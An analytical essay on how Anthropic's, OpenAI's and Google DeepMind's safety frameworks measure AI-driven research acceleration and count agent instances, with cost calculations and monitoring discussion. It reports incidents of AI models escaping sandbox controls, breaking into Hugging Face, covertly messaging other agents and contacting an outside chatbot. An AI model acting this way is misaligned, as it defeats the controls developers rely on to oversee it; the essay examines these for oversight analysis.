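In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a figure for the size of the company's internal deployment. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and Claude was leading 26% of research work. The paper presents these figures as a snapshot and proposes that AI companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide up their computing power.

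The count includes agents working at the same moment, so it is close to the size of a fleet rather than the total number of agents started that day. It covers only one platform, so it omits agents running elsewhere in the company and instances serving customers. The internal total is therefore at least 30,000 and could be much higher. If staff on the platform can choose between models, the 30,000 agents would be split among fleets of different models.

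Comparing the figure with the size of the research staff doesn't show how many AI colleagues each researcher has, because an agent counted in it could be running a month-long project or just renaming files. The count also doesn't show whether the agents work together, which matters because thirty thousand agents working on one problem would be very different from thirty thousand working on separate tasks.

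Under the replacement condition, the illustrative company with 1,000 researchers could spend up to $5 billion a year on AI labour, so a fleet of 30,000 agents would qualify if each cost no more than about $167,000 a year. The company would then have 30 agents per researcher. A researcher who did nothing but supervise them for an eight-hour day would have 16 minutes for each. At this scale, people can't read everything the agents do, so oversight has to depend heavily on automated monitoring.

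The 26% figure is more informative about the threshold than the 30,000 figure. It suggests that Anthropic was still some way from replacing its whole research staff, since people were leading most of the work. It also limits how much the research that Claude led could have sped up Anthropic's research overall. If the 26% is a share of the time that research used to take, and Claude now does that share instantly while people do the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long as before, making research about 1.35 times as fast. A much larger speedup would have to come mostly from AI helping with work that people still led.

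Claude's share of Anthropic's research may rise quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data by the writer Benjamin Todd. In it, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such extrapolation is risky because the last part of a job is often the hardest to automate.

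Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use their AIs with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. The figure is offhand, but even if it is a hundred times too high, a company could do things with a model that an outside tester with an ordinary account would never see.

### November: METR's estimate of the company's pace

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they did the equivalent of two and a half full-time people's work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

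METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the rate of progress across a series of models. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

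The interval doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from choices about the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, and that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

The choice of models in the series makes a considerable difference. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the explanation that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He says someone who looked only at public models could argue for that explanation. Anthropic had put the acceleration at about 1.7 in an earlier document, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 with the more recent internal models.

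Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the case that progress has doubled.

Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in messier work. Still, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative to AI as the cause, did not explain the acceleration.

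METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Whether that share is enough to meet the threshold depends on how one reads Anthropic's policy, which compares current progress with both the fastest earlier pace and the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

On METR's central figure, Anthropic's progress would be 1.9 times the old pace, an increase of 0.9. AI contributes 80% of that increase, or 0.72, and other causes contribute 0.18. Without AI, progress would therefore run at 1.18 times the old pace. Anthropic's progress would be close to double the old pace, but only about 1.6 times (1.9/1.18) the pace it would have had without AI, which is well short of double.

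To meet a strict version of both comparisons, with AI still responsible for 80%, the overall acceleration r would have to satisfy

r ≥ 2 × (1 + 0.2 × (r − 1))

which gives r ≥ 2.67, near the top of METR's interval. However, this is probably stricter than Anthropic intended. The policy separately requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that requirement would be pointless if automation already had to account for all of it. On the looser reading, 80% is plenty. The sum also assumes that other causes would have kept progress slightly above its old pace. If it would have slowed without AI, AI's contribution is larger.

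Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She also estimated that for AI to double overall progress, it would have to help researchers improve their methods about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. As in Anthropic's 81-fold example, faster improvement in methods has to make up for training compute, whose growth AI doesn't speed up. Because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3 from then on.

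Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which these are about equally important. If L is labour and C is computing power for experiments, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(L × C)

With C unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra guesses that AI is now multiplying labour by about ten. Her estimate rests on a chain of rough assumptions, and she says that a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

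Her result helps explain why counting agents is a poor way to measure acceleration. Cotra compares a tenfold gain in this sense to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That differs from giving each researcher nine new colleagues, who would need instructions and get in each other's way. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people. A fleet of 30,000 agents might produce that effect or much less, depending on how much of the researchers' work it speeds up. If Claude did its 26% of research instantly, people would still have to do the remaining 74% about 7.4 times as fast for the whole to go ten times as fast.

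Readers can't check METR's judgement properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether they affected its findings, and could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern for evidence about how to do AI research faster. But the redactions leave the public relying mainly on the benchmark estimate, while METR relied more on other evidence.

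### A model below the threshold and a company past it

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during this period, and its position changed across its filings with the US securities regulator. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress.

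On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, reporting on the new model's abilities and risks. The company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also wrote that the model did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's research staff.

The next day, an amended filing stated that Anthropic had determined it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models.

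Anthropic can say without contradiction that its newest model hasn't met the threshold and that the company has. Under its policy, the company meets the threshold if it will "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, and it can expect a doubling that no existing model shows. Anthropic has not published its forecasts, so the following figures are invented. Suppose that capability scores used to rise by 10 points a year. If the models built so far imply a current pace of 19 points a year, the pace is 1.9 times what it was, which is short of a doubling. If the company forecasts a rise of 22 points over the coming year, it expects 2.2 times the old pace, which meets the threshold.

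A more basic difference is that a score describes a single model, while a rate of progress is calculated from at least two models and the time between them. If Anthropic had finished the same Mythos 5.2 a year later, the model would have had the same abilities but would have been evidence of much slower progress.

So it is unclear what it means for one model to meet a threshold for doubled progress. It could mean that the series of models ending with this one shows a doubling, or that using this model for research would cause one. In the second case, whether the model meets the threshold depends on how many instances the company runs. A single instance of Mythos 5.2 would hardly double a large company's progress, but tens of thousands might. METR uses similar shorthand when it writes that the models of 15 July may have crossed the threshold.

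The replacement condition is much better suited to a judgement about models. An evaluator can ask whether a fleet of Mythos 5.2 instances, within the cost limit, could do the research staff's work. Anthropic answered that this did not seem close to possible. The company therefore met its threshold through the other condition, where the number of instances doesn't matter.

A company that relies on expectations can act before an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores. Anthropic had admitted a week earlier that it recognised a past acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than scores, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing. Anthropic also doesn't specify in its filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

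The two documents also have different purposes, which may have affected their emphasis. A company selling shares has strong legal reasons to disclose a risk early, while a system card accompanies a product that the company has decided to release. This difference doesn't make either statement false, but the system card alone gave readers a much less alarming account than Anthropic gave its investors a day later.

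It is less clear what should follow when a company crosses a threshold but none of its existing models has. Some of Anthropic's planned measures, such as its logs of critical AI development work, apply naturally to a whole company. The logs would address a danger described in Anthropic's filing, that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work. Other measures, such as the planned systematic alignment assessments, apply to a particular model. These assessments examine whether a model has goals its developer did not intend, and Anthropic would have to decide whether to begin with Mythos 5.2 or wait for the models in its forecasts.

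Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. He noticed that Anthropic had removed the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold" from the new version of the filing. Anthropic could apparently have kept that sentence, since its new determination did not depend on any current model.

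## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its 2026 revisions

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has no counterpart to Anthropic's factor of 5. None of its thresholds limits the cost of AI labour or specifies a number of instances, but several imply many instances.

OpenAI wrote most of the framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels of danger for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while one at the Critical level needs them during development.

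| Area and level | What would meet the threshold | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, High | The effect of giving every researcher an engineer as an assistant | Outcome |
| Self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent | Per-instance (on the natural reading) |
| | or a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time | Outcome |
| Cybersecurity, High | Removing the limits on the scale of cyber operations | Outcome |
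| Cybersecurity, Critical | Attacking many hardened systems without human help, or planning and executing new kinds of attack | Per-instance (on the natural reading) |
| Biology, High | Enabling novices to make known weapons | Uplift |
| Biology, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a new one | Uplift |
| | or completing the whole process without human help | Per-instance (on the natural reading) |

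The per-instance labels are the least certain, because in those clauses OpenAI refers to "the model" or "agent" in the singular but doesn't exclude several instances working together.

### An assistant for every researcher

A model reaches High for self-improvement if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research ...", compared with "those researchers' 2024 baseline". This is an outcome threshold because it concerns the model's effect on the company, but OpenAI expresses that effect as a number of workers, one assistant for each researcher.

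Producing this effect may take many more instances than there are researchers. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 1,000 instances if each one matches a mid-career engineer, but 40,000 if it takes 40 to match one. OpenAI doesn't specify how many instances it takes to match an engineer, and either fleet would meet the threshold regardless of what it costs to run.

The fleet would normally need at least one running instance per researcher, so that each has an assistant that is always available. But an instance that works at ten times human speed could serve ten researchers in turn, so 100 instances might be enough for 1,000 people.

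The word "impact" also makes the threshold depend on how OpenAI uses the model. A highly capable model that only 20 researchers are allowed to use has little impact on the company. But OpenAI assesses its models before deploying them, so it has to forecast the effect of instances that aren't running yet.

Cotra's model of research, in which the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, gives a rough estimate of the effect. If an assistant contributes as much as a researcher, which is a generous assumption, giving every researcher one would double the labour and make discovery about 1.4 times as fast.

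OpenAI's own figures suggest that it has passed that point. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. Taken at face value, that is like giving each researcher three assistants, which would quadruple total labour and, in the same simple model, double the rate of discovery. However, a day of "research output" is not a standard unit, and the agents may be doing the easier work.

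The only safeguard that OpenAI lists specifically for self-improvement at the High level is stronger security. A separate provision requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High in any area and can carry out a long attack without human direction. OpenAI mentions "large-scale internal deployment" only under cybersecurity, where it requires misalignment safeguards, and it doesn't define "large-scale". The phrase is oddly missing from self-improvement, the area where the size of the internal fleet matters most.

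### A superhuman agent, or five times the pace

At the Critical level, a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of OpenAI's two indicators is enough to meet this level.

The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". An evaluator could look for this in a single instance, although OpenAI doesn't explain how far the agent must surpass people, or at which parts of research. It is also unclear whether an agent with twenty subagents counts as one agent. A company might meet the condition with an agent so expensive that it could run only three copies, too few to transform its research.

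The opposite case is more worrying. If ten thousand agents, none of them superhuman, together did all of a company's research, no single agent would meet the leading indicator, so the company would have to wait for the lagging one.

The lagging indicator is a "generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", continued "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. At four weeks each, a company would build three generations of models in 12 weeks, or 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before it could be sure it had crossed the threshold.

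This is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling. At the 1.9-fold pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a 20-week generation would still take about ten and a half weeks. In Cotra's model, reaching the High threshold takes twice the labour, and making discovery five times as fast takes 25 times. She guessed that Anthropic's labour gain was about tenfold, so most of the acceleration that worries people in 2026 falls between OpenAI's two levels.

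OpenAI's rule is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified any.

### Scale in the cybersecurity and biology thresholds

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The number of instances is implicitly part of this definition, because a shortage of skilled hackers limits the number of attacks, and attackers can remove that limit by running many copies of a model that can do a hacker's job.

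Whether it does so in practice depends on the price. If an automated operation costs $200, a gang with $1 million can run 5,000 of them. If it costs $200,000, the gang can run only five, and computing power becomes the new bottleneck, even if the model is equally skilled in both cases. OpenAI clearly considered such differences when it chose which dangers to track, because one of its criteria is that the harm was not already possible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". But it did not include a figure for scale or cost in the threshold.

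Critics have also objected that AI might make human hackers far more capable long before it automates their work. METR made much the same point about Anthropic's research threshold.

A model with tools reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a high-level goal. The first criterion excludes human help but not help from other instances. "Many" systems might mean one instance working through them over a year, or a thousand instances attacking them all in one night, which would leave defenders far less time to respond.

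OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach this level. The card's summary describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than the framework's wording because a person could still guide some of the steps.

For biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI measures this uplift against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Critics have noted that the wording does not specify whether the model must enable one novice in ten thousand or all of them. The difference matters more as the number of users grows. If one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, a single attacker will almost certainly fail, but at least one of a very large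 number of attackers will probably succeed.

A model reaches the Critical level for biology if it can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new biological agent, or if it can complete the entire production process without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. As in cybersecurity, OpenAI doesn't specify whether one instance must run the whole process or several instances may divide it.

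### Testing the assistant and forecasting the fleet

OpenAI designs its capability tests to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available *scaffolds* (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). A scaffold might well run several instances, but the framework does not specify how many or set a budget. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

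Designing tests around an adversary makes sense for weapons but works less well for self-improvement, where the user to worry about is OpenAI itself, which has far more chips than any attacker.

The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 describes how OpenAI tested the model for self-improvement. OpenAI gave it several sets of programming and research tasks, including 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model had one graded attempt at each of the 20. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached the High threshold for self-improvement. One attempt per problem is a reasonable test of an assistant, but it doesn't measure the effect of giving every researcher one, which someone still has to judge.

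For Astra, OpenAI gave the self-improvement threshold less prominence than cybersecurity. The system card opens with seven main safety findings, none of which concerns AI research.

The card does state a budget in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. OpenAI reports how well Astra resists them as a function of the number of attempts, and with a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it resists all n. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. OpenAI could report research ability in a similar way, with scores for one instance, for a hundred, and for as many as it expects to run.

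The card also includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that staff had given Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a lower rate per task, but if OpenAI gave Astra twice as many tasks, it could expect about the same total number of serious flags as before.

The framework requires a new assessment when a "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" means the previous assessment no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's examples are fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant features. Increasing the number of instances from 1,000 to 100,000 would arguably qualify, but OpenAI doesn't list it as an example.

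### The breakout in July and the rewriting in August

Two problems with OpenAI's internal use of its models became public in July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited staff use in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring the model's full sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

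The other problem arose during an internal cybersecurity test, when an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how the model wrote files to an internal service for managing software packages, and how agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used that service to leave each other messages.

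OpenAI had set up separate agents, but they became a group without anyone at the company deciding that they should. After that, an inability argument based on tests of single instances would no longer have applied, even if the tests had correctly found that one isolated agent could not cause some harm.

OpenAI was also not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

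On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. It had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. It had also begun to monitor all use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

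The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitors, so watching 10,000 agents takes about as much as running another 2,000. Automated oversight can grow with the number of agents, but it is harder to expand the staff who respond to alarms.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models, which was to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused but let others continue if they met its new security requirements, and it released the model less than a month after its initial determination. OpenAI says it greatly strengthened its protections, including encryption of the model's weights, tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and an initial period of restricted use. This answer is reasonable if those measures are the missing standard for Critical models, but in August OpenAI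 was still describing the work as under way.

### Safety cases and reviews before staff use

In September, OpenAI proposed a new unit of assessment, the training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing "any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

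For some purposes, a training run is a better unit to assess than a finished model, because reinforcement learning runs many instances at once, often with tools, before anyone has established how the model behaves. A safety case for the run could include how many instances are active and whether they can reach one another, both of which mattered in July.

OpenAI needed such precautions that same month, when an agent in a training exercise on 20 September used a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*,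 OpenAI also decided in September not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage.

During research, models run in isolated environments without internet access. Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment, partly by replaying records of past Codex work, and checks how easily it can monitor the model. It does this because staff use gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests, with outside testers for the most capable models. After release, its investigators can combine evidence from several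 accounts, which is useful against an attacker who splits a project among many instances so that each request looks harmless.

One reason OpenAI gives for strict controls during research is that researchers sometimes use larger multi-agent setups than the public does. Its example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, which an internal system solved in September. TechSpot reports that OpenAI ran up to 10,000 agents, probably at a cost of millions of dollars. If 10,000 agents cost $5 million, or $500 each, an evaluation that gave one instance a $500 budget would have measured one ten-thousandth of that effort.

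Even so, the stages differ by who uses the model and what it can reach, and none sets a maximum number of instances or a limit on computing power. OpenAI's other policy document from 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does use thresholds for computing power, but these come from European law and cover the computing power used to train a model, not to run it.

OpenAI has been more specific about time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research workload and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. With 10,000 agents running, 35 seconds allows about 97 hours of combined agent work. The two and a half hours OpenAI took in September would allow 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years. A time limit adequate for one agent may therefore be far too long for many running at once. Since the system already tracks every research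 workload, OpenAI could presumably also use it to enforce a limit on the number of instances.

### Rivals, persuasion and self-copying

The most disputed change in the 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI's defence is that the clause requires it to publicly acknowledge any adjustment, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the framework's changes, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing them voluntarily.

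The last condition depends heavily on scale. If a rival serves a dangerous model to a million people and OpenAI would serve a similar one to a hundred million, OpenAI could add most of the risk even with better safeguards. The condition would prevent this only if OpenAI's assessment included the number of users or instances.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it requires society-wide solutions and doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that many of the solutions are societal but doesn't think that excuses OpenAI. Persuasion is another ability that becomes more dangerous as more instances run, because a model that changes few minds per thousand conversations could still change many across a country.

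OpenAI's original framework had a category called Model Autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources to expand its own operations. In 2025, OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked danger but moved self-copying to a list for further research, saying that its account of how self-copying would cause severe harm was not yet mature. This removal received less attention than others, but it matters most for counting instances because every calculation of fleet size so far has assumed that the operator decides how many instances run. If a model could copy itself onto other people's machines, the operator would no longer decide that number, and a system that stops work on OpenAI's own computers could not stop those copies.

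## The frameworks of Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0 of the policy, has two thresholds for AI research. One concerns the pace of AI progress. The other concerns whether AI can replace a team of researchers at about the same cost, which makes it the closest equivalent to Anthropic's clause with the factor of 5. Version 3.1 (2026) repeats both thresholds word for word but changes some of the rules around them.

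| Level in version 3.1 | What would meet the threshold | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, acceleration | Having been used to speed up AI progress substantially | Outcome |
| AI research, automation | Automating the work of any team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Cost-bounded |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helping people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Uplift |
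| Cyberattack | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Uplift |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Changing people's beliefs and behaviour enough to add severe expected harm | Uplift |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Evading basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a loss of control | Per-instance (on the natural reading) |

Google calls most of these "critical capability levels". The last is a "tracked" level, a category Google introduced in version 3.1 for risks that are significant but not severe.

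### A threshold in the past tense

A model meets the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Like other outcome thresholds, this one applies regardless of how many instances did the work.

Because the threshold is worded in the past tense, a model can't meet it until the acceleration has happened. If Google trained two identical models, ran ten thousand instances of one in its research teams and never ran the other, only the first could meet the threshold, although both would have the same abilities. This fits poorly with Google's own definition of a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm. Anthropic avoids the delay by counting progress that it expects. Google instead sets an "alert threshold", a warning level slightly below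 each critical level.

Google gives no figure for "substantially". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the dangers of automated research are too abstract and too new to model quantitatively, so the company chose levels that indicate "in a holistic sense" when stronger safeguards are needed. That is a fair reason to avoid false precision, but outsiders cannot tell whether a 1.3-fold acceleration would count as substantial, or whether the 1.9-fold pace that METR estimated for Anthropic would.

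Google DeepMind comes closest to assuming a number of instances in a note on evidence. For weapons, testers have to allow for attackers who try harder than they did to get dangerous help out of a model. For AI research, Google DeepMind doesn't expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than its own, so it may use its own research progress as evidence. In effect, the assumed number of instances is the number Google already runs. That is a sensible measure of the present, but only a lower bound on what the same model could do next year with ten times as many instances.

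Google also expects any acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It reasons that a thief who took only the weights would not get the whole system, so for the acceleration level it recommends protecting the weights at security level 3 on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. This argument works well for a criminal gang, which would lack both the workflows and the chips, but less well for a rival laboratory that has them.

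For the automation level, Google recommends the stricter security level 4 because the model could be catastrophic in the hands of an actor "with adequate computational resources". Someone who stole a model that can do a whole team's work would get most of the workflow with it, and their supply of chips would determine how many such teams they could run.

### One team, at about the same cost

A model meets the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". In the formula N = kSw/c, k is then close to 1 and S is the size of a team instead of the whole research staff. At the illustrative prices used earlier of $1 million a year for a researcher and $100,000 for an instance, up to 100 instances could replace a team of ten. That is ten instances per researcher, compared with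 50 under Anthropic's factor of 5.

"Any team" most naturally means whichever team one picks, including the best. It could also mean at least one team, so a model that replaced five people who clean training data might qualify. Google also doesn't define "team". The hundreds of people who build a large model might be one team or fifty, and the number of instances that count would depend on how they were divided.

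On either reading, the model has to replace only one team at a time, so the threshold doesn't account for the difficulty of coordinating enough instances to staff a whole company. A model could therefore meet the threshold without being able to replace the whole staff at the same cost ratio.

The threshold also covers only teams that improve capabilities, so a model that could do all of their work but no safety research would still meet it. This is a good feature because such a model would let a company build more powerful AI much faster without learning to control it any sooner. The model would presumably not meet Anthropic's condition, which requires replacing all research scientists and engineers, although it might meet Anthropic's separate condition on the pace of progress.

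"All-inclusive" settles a matter that Anthropic leaves open, whether the cost of experiments counts. If E is what the human team spends on experiments and F is what its AI replacement spends, the fleet stays within the limit as long as

Nc + F ≤ k(Sw + E)

When k is exactly 1 and both sides run the same experiments, E and F cancel, so including experiments does not change the limit. With a factor of 5, including them raised the limit in the earlier example from 50 instances per researcher to 130. Google's wording is therefore less sensitive to whether experiments are included, but it is quite sensitive to small departures from k = 1. The figures below are for a team of ten whose members cost $10 million a year and whose experiments cost another $20 million.

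| AI's total cost relative to the team's | AI's spending on experiments | Left for instances | Instances that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $20 million | $10 million | 100 |
| Equal | $10 million | $20 million | 200 |
| Equal | $25 million | $5 million | 50 |
| 20% higher | $20 million | $16 million | 160 |

In the second row, the AI chooses its experiments better and needs half as many, which frees enough money to double the number of instances. In the last row, if "approximately" permits 20% more spending, the developer can run 60% more instances, because all the extra money goes to AI labour.

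Training costs could matter even more. No model would ever qualify if Google charged a $1 billion training run to the one team it was replacing. Spreading the cost over everyone who uses the model is much more sensible and would make one team's share tiny, but the term "all-inclusive" doesn't by itself require this.

Replacing a team at equal cost would save no money and might not speed anything up, but Google could then expand its research by buying computing power, without finding and training more people. The threshold marks roughly the point at which a large budget can make up for a shortage of talent. It also gives less warning than a factor of 5 would.

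### From "large scale" to "high-risk"

The most relevant change in version 3.1 is to the rule on internal deployment. Under version 3.0, once a model reached either research level, Google had to approve a safety case before any external release or "large scale internal deployment". Version 3.0 didn't define "large scale". In version 3.1, the rule applies instead to "high-risk" internal deployment, meaning use by Google's employees that could enable severe threats. Google DeepMind's examples are automating AI research and building internal security infrastructure.

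This is an improvement in most respects. Ten instances with access to Google's security systems could do more damage than ten thousand that summarise meetings, yet under version 3.0 the ten would probably not have been reviewed. But Google has removed the only trigger in its framework that depended on quantity. A hundred thousand instances writing ordinary product code might not count as high-risk, even if they shared tools through which they could influence one another.

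After a model has crossed a threshold, the size of its deployment can still affect whether Google judges its safeguards to be good enough. When Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it may consider that "small-scale and private deployments" can pose substantially less risk than large or public ones. It gives no figure at which a deployment becomes large.

Version 3.1 also adds "inference compute", the computing power a model uses while working, to the resources that testers should supply where appropriate. Testers could use it to let one instance think for longer or to run several instances. Google doesn't specify an amount, but the addition makes it easier to justify testing a large group of agents.

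Other rules are less demanding. Google promises a full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but sets no matching deadline for internal use. A later version of a model needs reassessment if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement, but running more instances does not trigger one. Neither version of the framework makes the deployment safeguards for the research levels a condition of "further development", although Google's security measures for model weights do apply at that stage. OpenAI's breakout in July happened during an internal test, which might well have counted as development.

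*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". That reliance matters more for terms such as "team", "comparable" and "high-risk", whose meaning Google decides.

### Sixteen attempts by agents working alone

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro against both research levels in November 2025. It used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that would each take a person several hours, but left out two tasks that require internet access.

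For each of the other five tasks, Google DeepMind allowed 32 hours, divided into 16 two-hour attempts. It ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them and took the best score in each sample. On one task, which asks the agent to predict the results of a larger experiment, Google DeepMind used the average score instead, because the agent can't see its score and so couldn't choose its best attempt.

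Each attempt was a separate run, and Google combined the results arithmetically afterwards. The score is the expected best result of 16 instances working in parallel for two hours without communicating. It therefore includes some of the benefit of having many instances, but not the benefit of dividing work among them. None of the 16 could complete a project that needs ten hours of continuous effort.

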